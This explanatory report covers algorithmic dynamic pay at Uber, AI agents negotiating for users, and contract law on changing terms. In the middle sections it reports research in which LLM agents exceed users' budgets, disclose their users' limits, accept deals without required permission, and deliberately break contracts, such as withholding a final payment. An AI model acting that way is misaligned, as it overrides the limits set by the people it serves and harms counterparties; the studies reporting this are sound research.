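Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in February 2024 that the company was working on targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behavior, or "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Sharp says that dynamic pay works by continually testing what rates workers will accept. One London driver, Mehmet, told the TUC that his earnings stayed about the same whether he worked more or fewer hours, and he suspected a hidden cap.

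Drivers would see this pattern if there were a ratchet effect, but nobody outside Uber has shown that accepting a low-paying trip leads to lower offers later. The limited evidence points weakly the other way. In the Oxford data, drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing had accepted a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered. Their pay may have held up because they spent less time waiting, so this doesn't rule out a ratchet. A proper test would compare the offers made at the same moment to two drivers in the same place, only one of whom had been accepting low offers.

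A court case may produce better evidence. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven European countries. The foundation seeks compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm. Its claim relies on data protection law, including limits on decisions made solely by software, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

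The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera, which estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, with hourly pay down £3.44 after inflation. The Dutch figures were €7,500 a year since 2022 and €7.15 an hour. The UK hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall in the Oxford study, but the confirmation is weakened because one side of a lawsuit paid for the estimate and the two figures cover different periods. The Oxford study dates the change to 2023, whereas Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* starts with the fixed advance prices that Uber introduced from 2020 and dates variable commissions to 2022.

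The San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers protest Uber’s black box fare system* reports that an analyst named Sherman estimated Uber's share of US fares had reached 40% by the third quarter of 2023. Uber also disputed this figure, which a representative called "wildly and historically misleading".

### When flexible prices help both sides

A fixed price can also exclude some customers. In the earlier example, suppose four out of five customers value the service at 100 and one values it at 60. The firm's most profitable fixed price is now 100, so the fifth customer doesn't buy. If the firm could recognize that customer and offer a price of 55, the customer would be 5 better off and the firm would earn 55 more, without making anyone else worse off.

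Flexible pay can make a trip possible in the same way. Suppose a passenger will pay £8 and the nearest driver is 15 minutes away. With a fixed 25% commission, the driver would get £6 and probably refuse. With flexible pay, Uber can offer £9 and make up the loss elsewhere. The Oxford data include trips on which it paid the driver more than the fare. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) cites earlier research in which dynamic pricing kept drivers busier, shortened passengers' waits and left passengers better off overall.

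These benefits come from prices that respond to circumstances, such as a shortage of drivers, while the harm in the two-period example came from a price that responded to the customer's own earlier answer. One way to tell the two kinds of price apart is to ask whether a stranger in the same circumstances would get the same terms. A higher fare on a rainy night passes this test, and so does a lower premium for someone whose driving has become safer. A higher premium for someone who didn't shop around fails it. The FCA's renewal rule is roughly a legal version of this test. A price can pass the test and still be unfair, since a firm with no competitors can offer everyone the same bad terms.

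A firm can also keep pay flexible while limiting how much of the gain it takes. In February 2024, Lyft promised drivers in some US markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside charges. It also began showing them what the passenger paid for each trip and how Lyft divided it. Lyft could still vary the split from trip to trip. A driver with the £10 and £40 fares above would have kept £33 of the £50, and Lyft would have had to add £2 at the end of the week.

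Because Lyft introduced the change in some markets three months before others, Li and colleagues could compare drivers who had it with similar drivers who did not yet. They used data from Lyft on 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles. Drivers with the guarantee worked between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours for Lyft, depending on the statistical model, and earned more per hour and per trip. Li and colleagues found no loss to Lyft or passengers, partly because more available drivers attracted more riders.

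The gain to drivers as a whole was probably smaller. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who also worked for competing platforms responded most, so some of the extra hours may have come from a rival. The study followed drivers for only about three months after the change, too short to know whether Lyft would later recover the difference by lowering pay per trip.

### How much comes from the software?

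No study has separated the losses caused by automation from those caused by the unequal bargaining power that existed before it. The Oxford figures do allow a rough estimate of why drivers' hourly pay fell. A driver's pay per hour logged in equals pay per hour of driving multiplied by the share of time spent driving. The published averages imply that this share fell from about 60% to 53%. If it had stayed at 60%, drivers would have earned about £21.54 per hour logged in after the change. Lower pay while driving therefore accounts for about 66p of the £3.14 fall, and longer waits account for the other £2.48.

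Waiting depends heavily on how many drivers Uber signs up. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it little. Drivers who took part in the research blamed a recruitment drive for the waiting. This has more to do with the terms of the job than with pricing software. Automation could still cause some of the waiting, because software also allocates trips, and higher fares may have put off some passengers.

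Uber also took more from drivers without an algorithm when it raised its commission from 20% to 25% of every fare. That increase of five percentage points was larger than the four-point rise in its median share after dynamic pricing. Many drivers accept poor offers now because, as Khurram, another driver, told the TUC, "if I won't accept it, someone else will". Drivers accepted the earlier increase for the same reason.

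The insurance case also involved both causes. Insurers had the power to charge loyal customers more because those customers rarely left, and they would have had it without any software. Pricing models made it profitable to use that power selectively by identifying the customers who would probably stay. The FCA let insurers keep the models but barred them from charging more at renewal, and price walking fell sharply.

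Automation probably does most to weaken collective resistance. When Uber took 25% of every fare, drivers across the country could all object to the same figure. Now each trip has its own rate, and Sharp argues that this undermines collective bargaining because there is no wage rate to negotiate over. A driver who gets a bad offer has a few seconds to decide and can't easily tell whether others are getting the same one.

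## What happens when each side has its own AI agent?

An AI agent could help a party that is weak because it lacks time, information or bargaining skill, but the other side will also have an agent, which may be better. An Uber driver's agent could compare an offer with thousands of earlier trips in the few seconds the driver has to judge it. A small supplier's agent could contest every price cut that a retailer's software proposes, including cuts too small to justify an hour of the owner's time.

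### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees at its San Francisco office each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. The employees then met and swapped the goods.

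Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants filled in a survey before learning which market was real and that the models had differed.

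Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare their prices. Sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The mean price was $20.05, so switching the better model from the buyer to the seller would raise the price by about a quarter. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the price gaps may overstate Opus's advantage if its agents were better at finding promising deals, though people with Opus would benefit from that too.

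The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus's and Haiku's deals. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and each end meant the deal was unfair to one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, losses by Haiku's buyers and sellers could cancel out in that average. But people with Opus were not significantly more satisfied with their deals either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest real preference.

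In Anthropic's study, some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted their colleagues to think them nice. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for that, Anthropic found that the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sales, selling prices or purchase prices. Other research suggests that instructions can matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for their agents, and the outcomes varied more than when people bargained directly.

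The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. Companies bargaining for profit might choose and instruct their agents very differently.

### Better models and better bargainers

Weaker agents also did worse in simulations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate prices for real electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less.

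Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but they calculated it from the sale price, so profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. A seller that pays $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of its revenue and 70% of its profit. A small supplier that sells through a poor agent to a large buyer could be in this position. But the models are old, and few firms would now choose GPT-3.5, which did worst.

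Liang and Xu tested newer models in their supply chain negotiations. The two agents agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the seller kept about 65% of the joint gain and earned an average profit of $931. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, the seller kept 48% and earned an average of $680.

Across companies, though, the generally stronger model did not always bargain better. Alibaba's flagship in the study, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when selling to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% when selling to its two rivals. A firm that picks its agent from a general ranking of AI models may therefore get a poor negotiator.

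In Liang and Xu's main experiment, patience affected how agents split the gain more than any other factor they varied. Patience here means how much value each side lost with every round of delay. In the matchups between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 26% of the gain when they lost 60% a round and the seller lost 10%, and about 67% when those rates were reversed. Both agents knew both rates. A supplier that needs cash this week could lose more by letting its agent reveal this than by choosing the wrong model.

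They also counted contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, which every agent had instructions to reject. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the three oldest models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagships in none. Most of the oldest models' cases came from GPT-4o-mini, which accepted such contracts in 36.2% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before it answers. When flagships from different companies met, three of 1,440 negotiations ended in such a contract, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Liang and Xu recommend using a separate program to calculate each side's profit before signing, which could block these deals.

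### Agents that give away their user's position

An agent can also hurt its user by ignoring limits or revealing too much. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, buyers using Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and those using GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The other seven models stayed below 5%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user hoped to spend $500. Some agents told the seller their user's budget when asked, and then paid more than the list price.

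*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models on disputes between a person and an institution, such as seeking a refund or a lower medical bill. Each agent knew the worst terms its user would accept. The other side followed a fixed rule. If the agent revealed those terms, the other side offered exactly that and held firm. In one case, an agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and she got $145.

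The models revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Of all the agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach of duty to the user, such as disclosing private facts or accepting an offer without the required permission. For the most reliable model, the figure was 18%.

In some of the cases, the user tightened the limit partway through the negotiation. Of the agreements reached after that, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. An agent that revises a contract for months would face many such changes, since its owner's costs and plans will shift.

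Liu tested open-weight models of small and moderate size, with reasoning turned off or set low, so the leading commercial models may do better. The other side in the test was also harsher than most LLM agents. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found across five LLMs that the party with less information gained from its ignorance. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents understood what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to get better deals. This is only limited comfort to a consumer or small supplier, because a simple fixed rule, like the one in Liu's test, is enough for a company to exploit a limit it has learned.

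### Equal agents in unequal positions

Suppose both sides have the same model and it follows instructions perfectly. One side may still need the deal more.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a board game called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same model each try to reach a goal. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same color. One player has red chips and the other has blue. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. On 40 of the 80 boards, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help.

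The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, players broke an average of 32% of them. On the unequal boards, no model reached a result in which both players did better than they could have done alone.

The players could then negotiate a contract before the game, listing which squares each would pay for, and a program enforced it. On the unequal boards, these binding terms raised the weaker blue player's average score by 68%, while the stronger red player's score did not change significantly.

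The results were much more lopsided, however, under another type of contract, in which the players bargained over a share of the points for finishing. A red player that made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average. The blue player may have done well under the first type because the models failed to find a way for the red player to use its advantage when the terms were about squares. If so, the blue player's gain could shrink as models improve.

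Contracts kept in ordinary language also did worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the program-enforced contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% when the contract was the players' conversation, interpreted by another LLM at each move. In that last case, the players proposed fewer of the extra trades they needed, often because they thought the contract already covered those trades.

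### Contracts that agents write and break

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) used a more realistic contract and stronger models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer and a caterer agree on deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks of alternating payment and production. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, some deliveries arrive short and food spoils.

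The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Unless prompted, they never included a clause specifying what would happen if the caterer fell short, such as a smaller next payment or a larger next delivery. In 15.1% of the contracts, at least one party was no better off than with no deal. In one of the least predictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Liang and Xu's flagship models had almost never accepted loss-making contracts, but they played a simpler game, and their prompts gave them the payoff formulas. Avoiding a bad deal seems to be much harder when an agent has to work out for itself what a long contract is worth.

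A contract with no clause for a bad delivery will soon need revising. In this test the agents couldn't renegotiate, so they had to carry out the contract as written or break it.

To see how often the models would break a contract, Sajja and Zimmermann gave them 180 ready-made contracts and paired each model with a program that kept its side as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 did so in 42% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. Making the contracts easier to satisfy didn't change these rates much.

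The agents had been told to maximize their own gain, and they faced no court and no future business with the other side. The breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when they were told either not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the other side again. These instructions also cut their earnings, so an owner who profits from breach may prefer to leave them out.

When the parties can revise a contract, an agent can profit just by threatening to breach it. A catering customer, for example, can demand a discount by threatening to withhold the last payment. By then the caterer has already delivered the food and is in a similar position to the sellers in Yao and colleagues' hold-up game, who accepted every low offer once they had done the work.

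### Does a small disadvantage grow?

None of these experiments tested revisions to a contract already in force. Sajja and Zimmermann list renegotiation as future work, and so do Wyse and colleagues. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same group of LLM agents negotiates repeatedly and can carry trust from one game to the next, but each game is about a new deal. Any claim about whether a weaker agent's losses build up over many revisions therefore still rests on assumptions.

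Suppose the box maker's agent is slightly worse than the buyer's, which costs the box maker 2 cents a box in each revision. The price it would get with an equally good agent stays at $1.00. Call the difference between that price and the actual one the gap, and let r be the share of the gap that carries over from one revision to the next. Then

new gap = r × old gap + 2 cents

| r | Gap after 1 revision | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
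|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 cents | 2 cents | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| 0.5 | 2 cents | 3.9 cents | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| 1 | 2 cents | 10 cents | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| 1.05 | 2 cents | 11 cents | 25 cents | 66 cents |

If each revision starts afresh, for example from current rival quotes, r is 0. The box maker loses 2 cents on every box for as long as the contract lasts, but the gap never widens. For any r below 1, the gap levels off at 2/(1 − r) cents. If each revision starts from the current price and nothing pulls it back toward the market price, r is 1 and the gap grows by 2 cents each time. r can exceed 1 if losing weakens the box maker further, perhaps because it can no longer afford a good agent or has become more dependent on this buyer.

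The main question is therefore what the agents treat as their starting point. Cosentino and colleagues found that final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If that also holds for revision, and the current price serves as the opening offer, r could be close to 1. Rival quotes would lower r. The growth is also limited, because at some point the box maker does better by leaving. That limit is higher for a supplier that has just bought tooling for a single buyer than for one with many customers.

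The 2 cents could change as well. A buyer's agent that learns from each round could win more in the next, but most of the models in *E-Commerce Bench* failed to do this. The strongest learner, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, did get progressively lower prices, though it comes from the same team that built the benchmark. The agents could keep only 20 notes of their own once older parts of the conversation had dropped out of view. A large buyer can give its agent a record of every past negotiation, which might help it learn faster than the agents in the test.

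The box maker could also buy a better agent. This would reduce the new loss in each revision to zero, but the effect on past losses depends on r. If r is 0.5, the existing gap halves with every revision. If r is 1, a box maker that upgrades after ten revisions stays 20 cents behind, because the new agent starts from a bad price. To recover the money, it would have to reopen the original terms or bring in a rival offer.

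First, the box maker has to know it is losing. The people represented by Haiku in Project Deal saw little wrong with their deals, and owners who don't notice a loss are unlikely to replace their agent or to refuse when it asks for approval.

### What an agent can do for the weaker party

Even a second-rate AI agent could help the many weaker parties who now have nobody bargaining for them, such as the Walmart suppliers on standard terms and the British insurance customers who didn't shop around.

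If AI agents made disputes less expensive, a buyer would lose much of the advantage of making many small cuts instead of one large one. Suppose a buyer's revision costs a supplier $30, and disputing it would take an hour that the owner values at $50. The owner lets it pass, and the buyer can repeat it every month. If an agent can dispute the change for $1 and wins back half the money on average, the supplier gains $14 from each dispute.

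Agents can also arrange deals that people wouldn't have bothered with. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents sold a bag of 19 ping-pong balls and arranged for one employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. Afterward, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. The number of deals probably overstates the benefit, because Anthropic had given everyone money to spend and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

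If good models are cheap, a small supplier can use the same one as a large retailer, which would remove much of the advantage that Opus users had over Haiku users. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes access to agents from their quality and number, and the retailer could still have more of them. It can run thousands at once and compare what they learn from different suppliers. Trade associations or drivers' groups might be able to do something similar by pooling their members' data.

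*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports two proposals for protecting people with weaker agents: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials could work when someone is choosing whom to trade with, but they would not help a supplier already bound to a buyer with a better agent. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms hold over their users.

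An AI agent most plausibly helps people who have alternatives but don't use them. An insurance customer's agent can get ten quotes before every renewal and switch if the insurer has raised the price. A driver's agent can compare offers from several platforms, but where only one platform has enough passengers, even an excellent agent can do little more than tell the driver that the offer is bad.

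## What does the law require when terms change?

A supplier or driver with nowhere else to go may still have a legal right to refuse a change. Under ordinary contract law, one party can't alter a contract alone. A proposed change is an offer, which binds the other party only if they accept it. If the buyer in the box contract announces that it will pay 96 cents a box instead of 98, the box maker can refuse and insist on 98 cents until the contract ends.

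Many standard contracts include a clause that lets one party change the terms later. The other party has agreed in advance to changes it hasn't seen, and most disputes are about the limits of that power. American courts mainly ask whether the other party knew about the change. Under EU consumer law, it also matters whether the original contract explained why and how the terms might change, and whether the customer can realistically leave.

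### Notice and good faith in the United States

*Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) concerned a telephone customer whose service had passed from AOL to Talk America. Talk America posted a revised contract on its website, with a clause that sent disputes to private arbitration instead of court, and tried to enforce the clause when the customer sued. According to Stanford CIS (2007), no federal appeals court had previously decided whether posting new terms was enough to bind an existing customer.

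The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that revised terms do not bind customers who were not notified of them. As Internet Cases explains in *New provisions in online terms of service of no effect without notice*, the court treated the revised contract as an offer, which nobody can accept without knowing about it. Continued use of the service could count as acceptance only after proper notice. The court also held that customers have no duty to keep checking a contract for changes.

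The ruling did not define proper notice. Goldman adds in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice* that it left unclear whether AOL's original contract had allowed one-sided changes. The same court considered such a clause in a later case involving the credit bureau Experian. A customer had agreed in 2014 that using the website would bind her to future versions of the terms. She visited it in 2018, the day before she sued, and argued that the newer terms let her go to court. The law firm Carlton Fields reports that the 2014 terms still applied, to Experian's benefit, because both parties need notice of new terms even under a change clause.

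A company's power to change any term can also work against it. In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas considered a claim that Blockbuster had illegally shared customers' video rental choices with their Facebook friends. The law sets damages at $2,500 per violation. Blockbuster relied on an arbitration clause, but its contract also let it change any term "at its sole discretion", with or without notice, effective as soon as it posted the new version.

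In April 2009 the court refused to enforce the arbitration clause because Blockbuster could drop its own promise to arbitrate at any time, which made that promise legally empty, or "illusory." The court ruled this way even though Blockbuster had not tried to rewrite the clause after the dispute arose. It contrasted the clause with one used by Halliburton, which the Texas Supreme Court had upheld. Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about, and it had to give 10 days' notice before ending the arbitration agreement.

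A 2009 post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Stop Saying "We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want"!*, described Blockbuster's clause as standard in the industry. Blockbuster argued in its *Appellants Brief* that the court had misread Texas law. The brief also raised the question of how far businesses can enforce online agreements while keeping the power to modify them.

*Harris* is less useful against a price increase, because even if a court struck out a price clause, a company could usually end a monthly subscription and offer a new one at the higher price.

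American courts often avoid calling a power illusory by reading a duty of good faith into it. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that almost every state has adopted, requires a party with the power to fix a price to do so in good faith. This means acting honestly and observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Under the official comment, a "posted price" normally meets the standard. This shortcut makes sense when everyone pays the posted price, because a seller that sets it too high loses customers who are free to leave. A seller whose system gives each customer a different price has no posted price to rely on.

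Good faith can also limit which subjects a company may change. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court held that a bank could not use its change clause to add an arbitration clause, because the original contract had not dealt with anything similar. This limit gives customers little protection against price rises, because they expect a change clause to cover prices.

### The FTC's warning and newer American rules

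Consumer protection law can prohibit some changes that contract law allows. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned companies against loosening their data practices, for instance to train AI, while telling customers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) notes that the agency cited its case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which had changed its privacy policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data.

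The warning came in a blog post about data, so it is not a rule and does not address prices. It would still matter to a company that collected usage records to fix bugs and now wants to use them in its pricing software.

The FTC later tried to regulate subscriptions directly with a "click to cancel" rule, which would have made leaving a subscription as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. Since July 2025, California has required companies to give 7 to 30 days' notice of a change in a subscription fee, with instructions for cancelling. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Neither law limits the size of an increase.

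### Reasons, methods and exits in the European Union

The EU's unfair terms directive of 1993 covers consumer contracts that the parties did not negotiate individually. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, or raise the price without letting the consumer cancel.

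The annex makes an exception for open-ended contracts, in which a company may reserve the right to change the conditions if it gives reasonable notice and the customer is free to leave. The annex also allows price indexes if the contract explicitly describes how the price will vary.

In *RWE Vertrieb AG v Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V* (2013), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained how national courts should judge a clause that allows price changes. The German gas supplier RWE had raised prices four times between 2003 and 2005, and a consumer association sued it for €16,128.63 on behalf of 25 customers. RWE's clause followed a German rule written for another type of gas contract. It let RWE change the price without stating grounds, conditions or limits, as long as customers got notice and could terminate. During those years, however, the customers had no other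 supplier to switch to.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *A standard term in consumer contracts remains subject to review for unfairness* (2013), gives two main criteria:

- The contract must state the reason for price changes and the method of making them clearly enough for the consumer to foresee the changes. Telling customers about each increase later, and reminding them that they can leave, can't in principle make up for missing information at the start.
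- The right to leave must be usable in practice. It is not if the procedure or the market gives the customer no real chance of changing supplier.

The court left the final decision to the German courts, and later that year Germany's Federal Court of Justice held the clause invalid. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled on customers whom energy companies were legally required to supply. According to European Sources' *Judgment in Joined Cases C-359/11 and C-400/11* (2014), those customers must be told the reasons, preconditions and scope of a price increase before it takes effect.

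These rules restrict the power to change a price more than the price itself. Under the directive, a court generally can't rule that a plainly stated price is too high. The directive also doesn't protect businesses, so the box maker can't rely on it.

Article 19 of the EU's 2019 digital content directive governs changes to digital services. During a continuing contract, a provider may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service as promised only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason for them. The provider must explain the change clearly and may not charge extra for it. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must give reasonable advance notice and the consumer can leave free of charge within 30 days, unless the provider lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost.

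### When silence counts as consent

A company can propose a change and treat silence as agreement, instead of claiming a power to change terms. Under the terms of Postbank, a German bank, customers counted as accepting any change the bank proposed unless they objected within two months.

In April 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a bank's clauses treating customers' silence as acceptance of new terms were invalid. Silence is not normally acceptance in German law, and the clauses would have let the bank change almost the whole contract, including what customers paid and what they got for it. The court required a real agreement for changes that important. In 2024 it held that a savings bank customer had not accepted new account fees simply by continuing to use the account, even after more than three years.

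Clicking a button to agree to new terms does not always count as accepting them. In 2025 a regional court in Cologne heard the case of a Netflix customer who had clicked to agree to price increases. The court did not regard the click as acceptance of a new offer, because Netflix had presented the increases as changes it was entitled to make. The customer recovered about €200.

American courts are more willing to treat silence as consent. After *Douglas*, a customer who receives proper notice and keeps using the service has probably agreed to the new terms, at least if the original contract provided that continued use counts as agreement.

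### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the 27 national versions of an older directive on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation. The Parliament and the Council of member states have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) includes a timetable in which the proposal becomes fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

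Under Article 20 of the EU proposal, a free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer actively accepted. Busch, a law professor, welcomes this but points out that a company could avoid the rule by charging €1 for the trial. Automatic extensions fall under separate articles on reminders (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*).

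The proposal does much less about individual prices. Article 13 would ban personalized pricing only where it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The company would not have to collect extra data to find out.

Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (William Fry, Legal 500, 2026), consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price) or none. If the agent's provider has a conflict of interest, such as a commission from the seller, the agent would have to disclose it and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. This would protect consumers from an agent that serves other interests, but it does not regulate the system a company uses to revise its own prices.

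Consumers would still have to choose sensible settings. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the proposal's rules on addictive design, which mostly require an off switch.

### Who answers for what the software does?

A company can't escape a contract merely because software made it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every US state except New York, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one. In their comments, the drafters anticipated programs that learn from experience and invited courts to interpret the law accordingly.

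The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), written by the United Nations body for trade law, takes a similar approach. It has no force until a country enacts it. The parties can agree on who is treated as having taken an automated action. If they haven't, it is the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. An optional article makes an exception if that person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

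Suppose a customer tells her agent never to pay more than €12 a month for a subscription, and the agent accepts €14. Under the model law, she would normally be bound unless the company knew or should have known about the limit. In Liu's tests, some agents accepted offers without the required permission, so this could happen often. The American statute lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, but not mistakes made by their own agent.

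Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a mistake between two programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017 a fault cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. Its system then forced two other customers to buy ether, and almost the only offers left were B2C2's. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when market data was missing, though the normal price was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

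A party can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed between writing the program and the trades taking place. He had not set the price to exploit a mistaken buyer, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. One judge dissented and would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognized an obvious mistake.

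The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. B2C2's programmer had written the number 10 and could explain why. But nobody writes the prices that an LLM agent will offer, so its developer may have no relevant belief about them. The dissenting judge's test would be easier to apply to LLMs.

About a month before the trades, Quoine had also posted a document on its website saying it could cancel trades made at abnormal prices. The courts held that the document had not become part of Quoine's contract with B2C2, much as the revised terms had not bound Douglas.

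### A subscription with a new price every month

Suppose a company stores a customer's 40,000 family photos for 10 euros or dollars a month, depending on where she lives. Its contract lets it change the price after 14 days' notice by email, and counts continued use as agreement. Each month an AI system estimates how likely she is to leave and raises her price by 3%. After a year she pays 14.26 a month and has paid a total of 26.18 more than she would have at the original price. Her neighbor, whom the system rates as more likely to leave, still pays 10.

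In the United States, courts would probably uphold the increases. The emails give her the notice that Douglas lacked, and the 14 days' notice falls within California's limits. In New York, the company might also have to disclose that an algorithm used her data. She could argue that raising a price because someone seems unlikely to leave is bad faith, but the company would reply that charging what customers will pay is ordinary business. American courts have not settled how good faith applies to this kind of pricing.

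In the EU, she has a much better case. The contract gives no reason or method for price changes, so she could not have foreseen them, and the emails don't fix that. Moving 40,000 photos may also be so hard that it's doubtful she could use her right to leave. In 2023 a Berlin appeals court rejected price clauses used by Netflix and Spotify, partly because they let the companies raise prices when costs rose without requiring cuts when costs fell. The photo company's clause isn't tied to costs. If a court found it unfair, the increases would not bind her and she could seek a refund.

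The company could add a sentence saying that its prices depend on "predicted customer behavior", but the customer still couldn't work out next month's price. A formula tied to a published index of storage costs would be much safer, because both parties could calculate the price.

The company might do better to sell a series of one-month contracts. Each price would then be a new offer instead of a change to an existing agreement, so the rules on changing terms would apply less often. A court could still treat the contracts as one continuing agreement if the subscription renewed automatically, but it would be hard to use those rules to protect customers who actively bought each month.

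### Where the rules fit poorly

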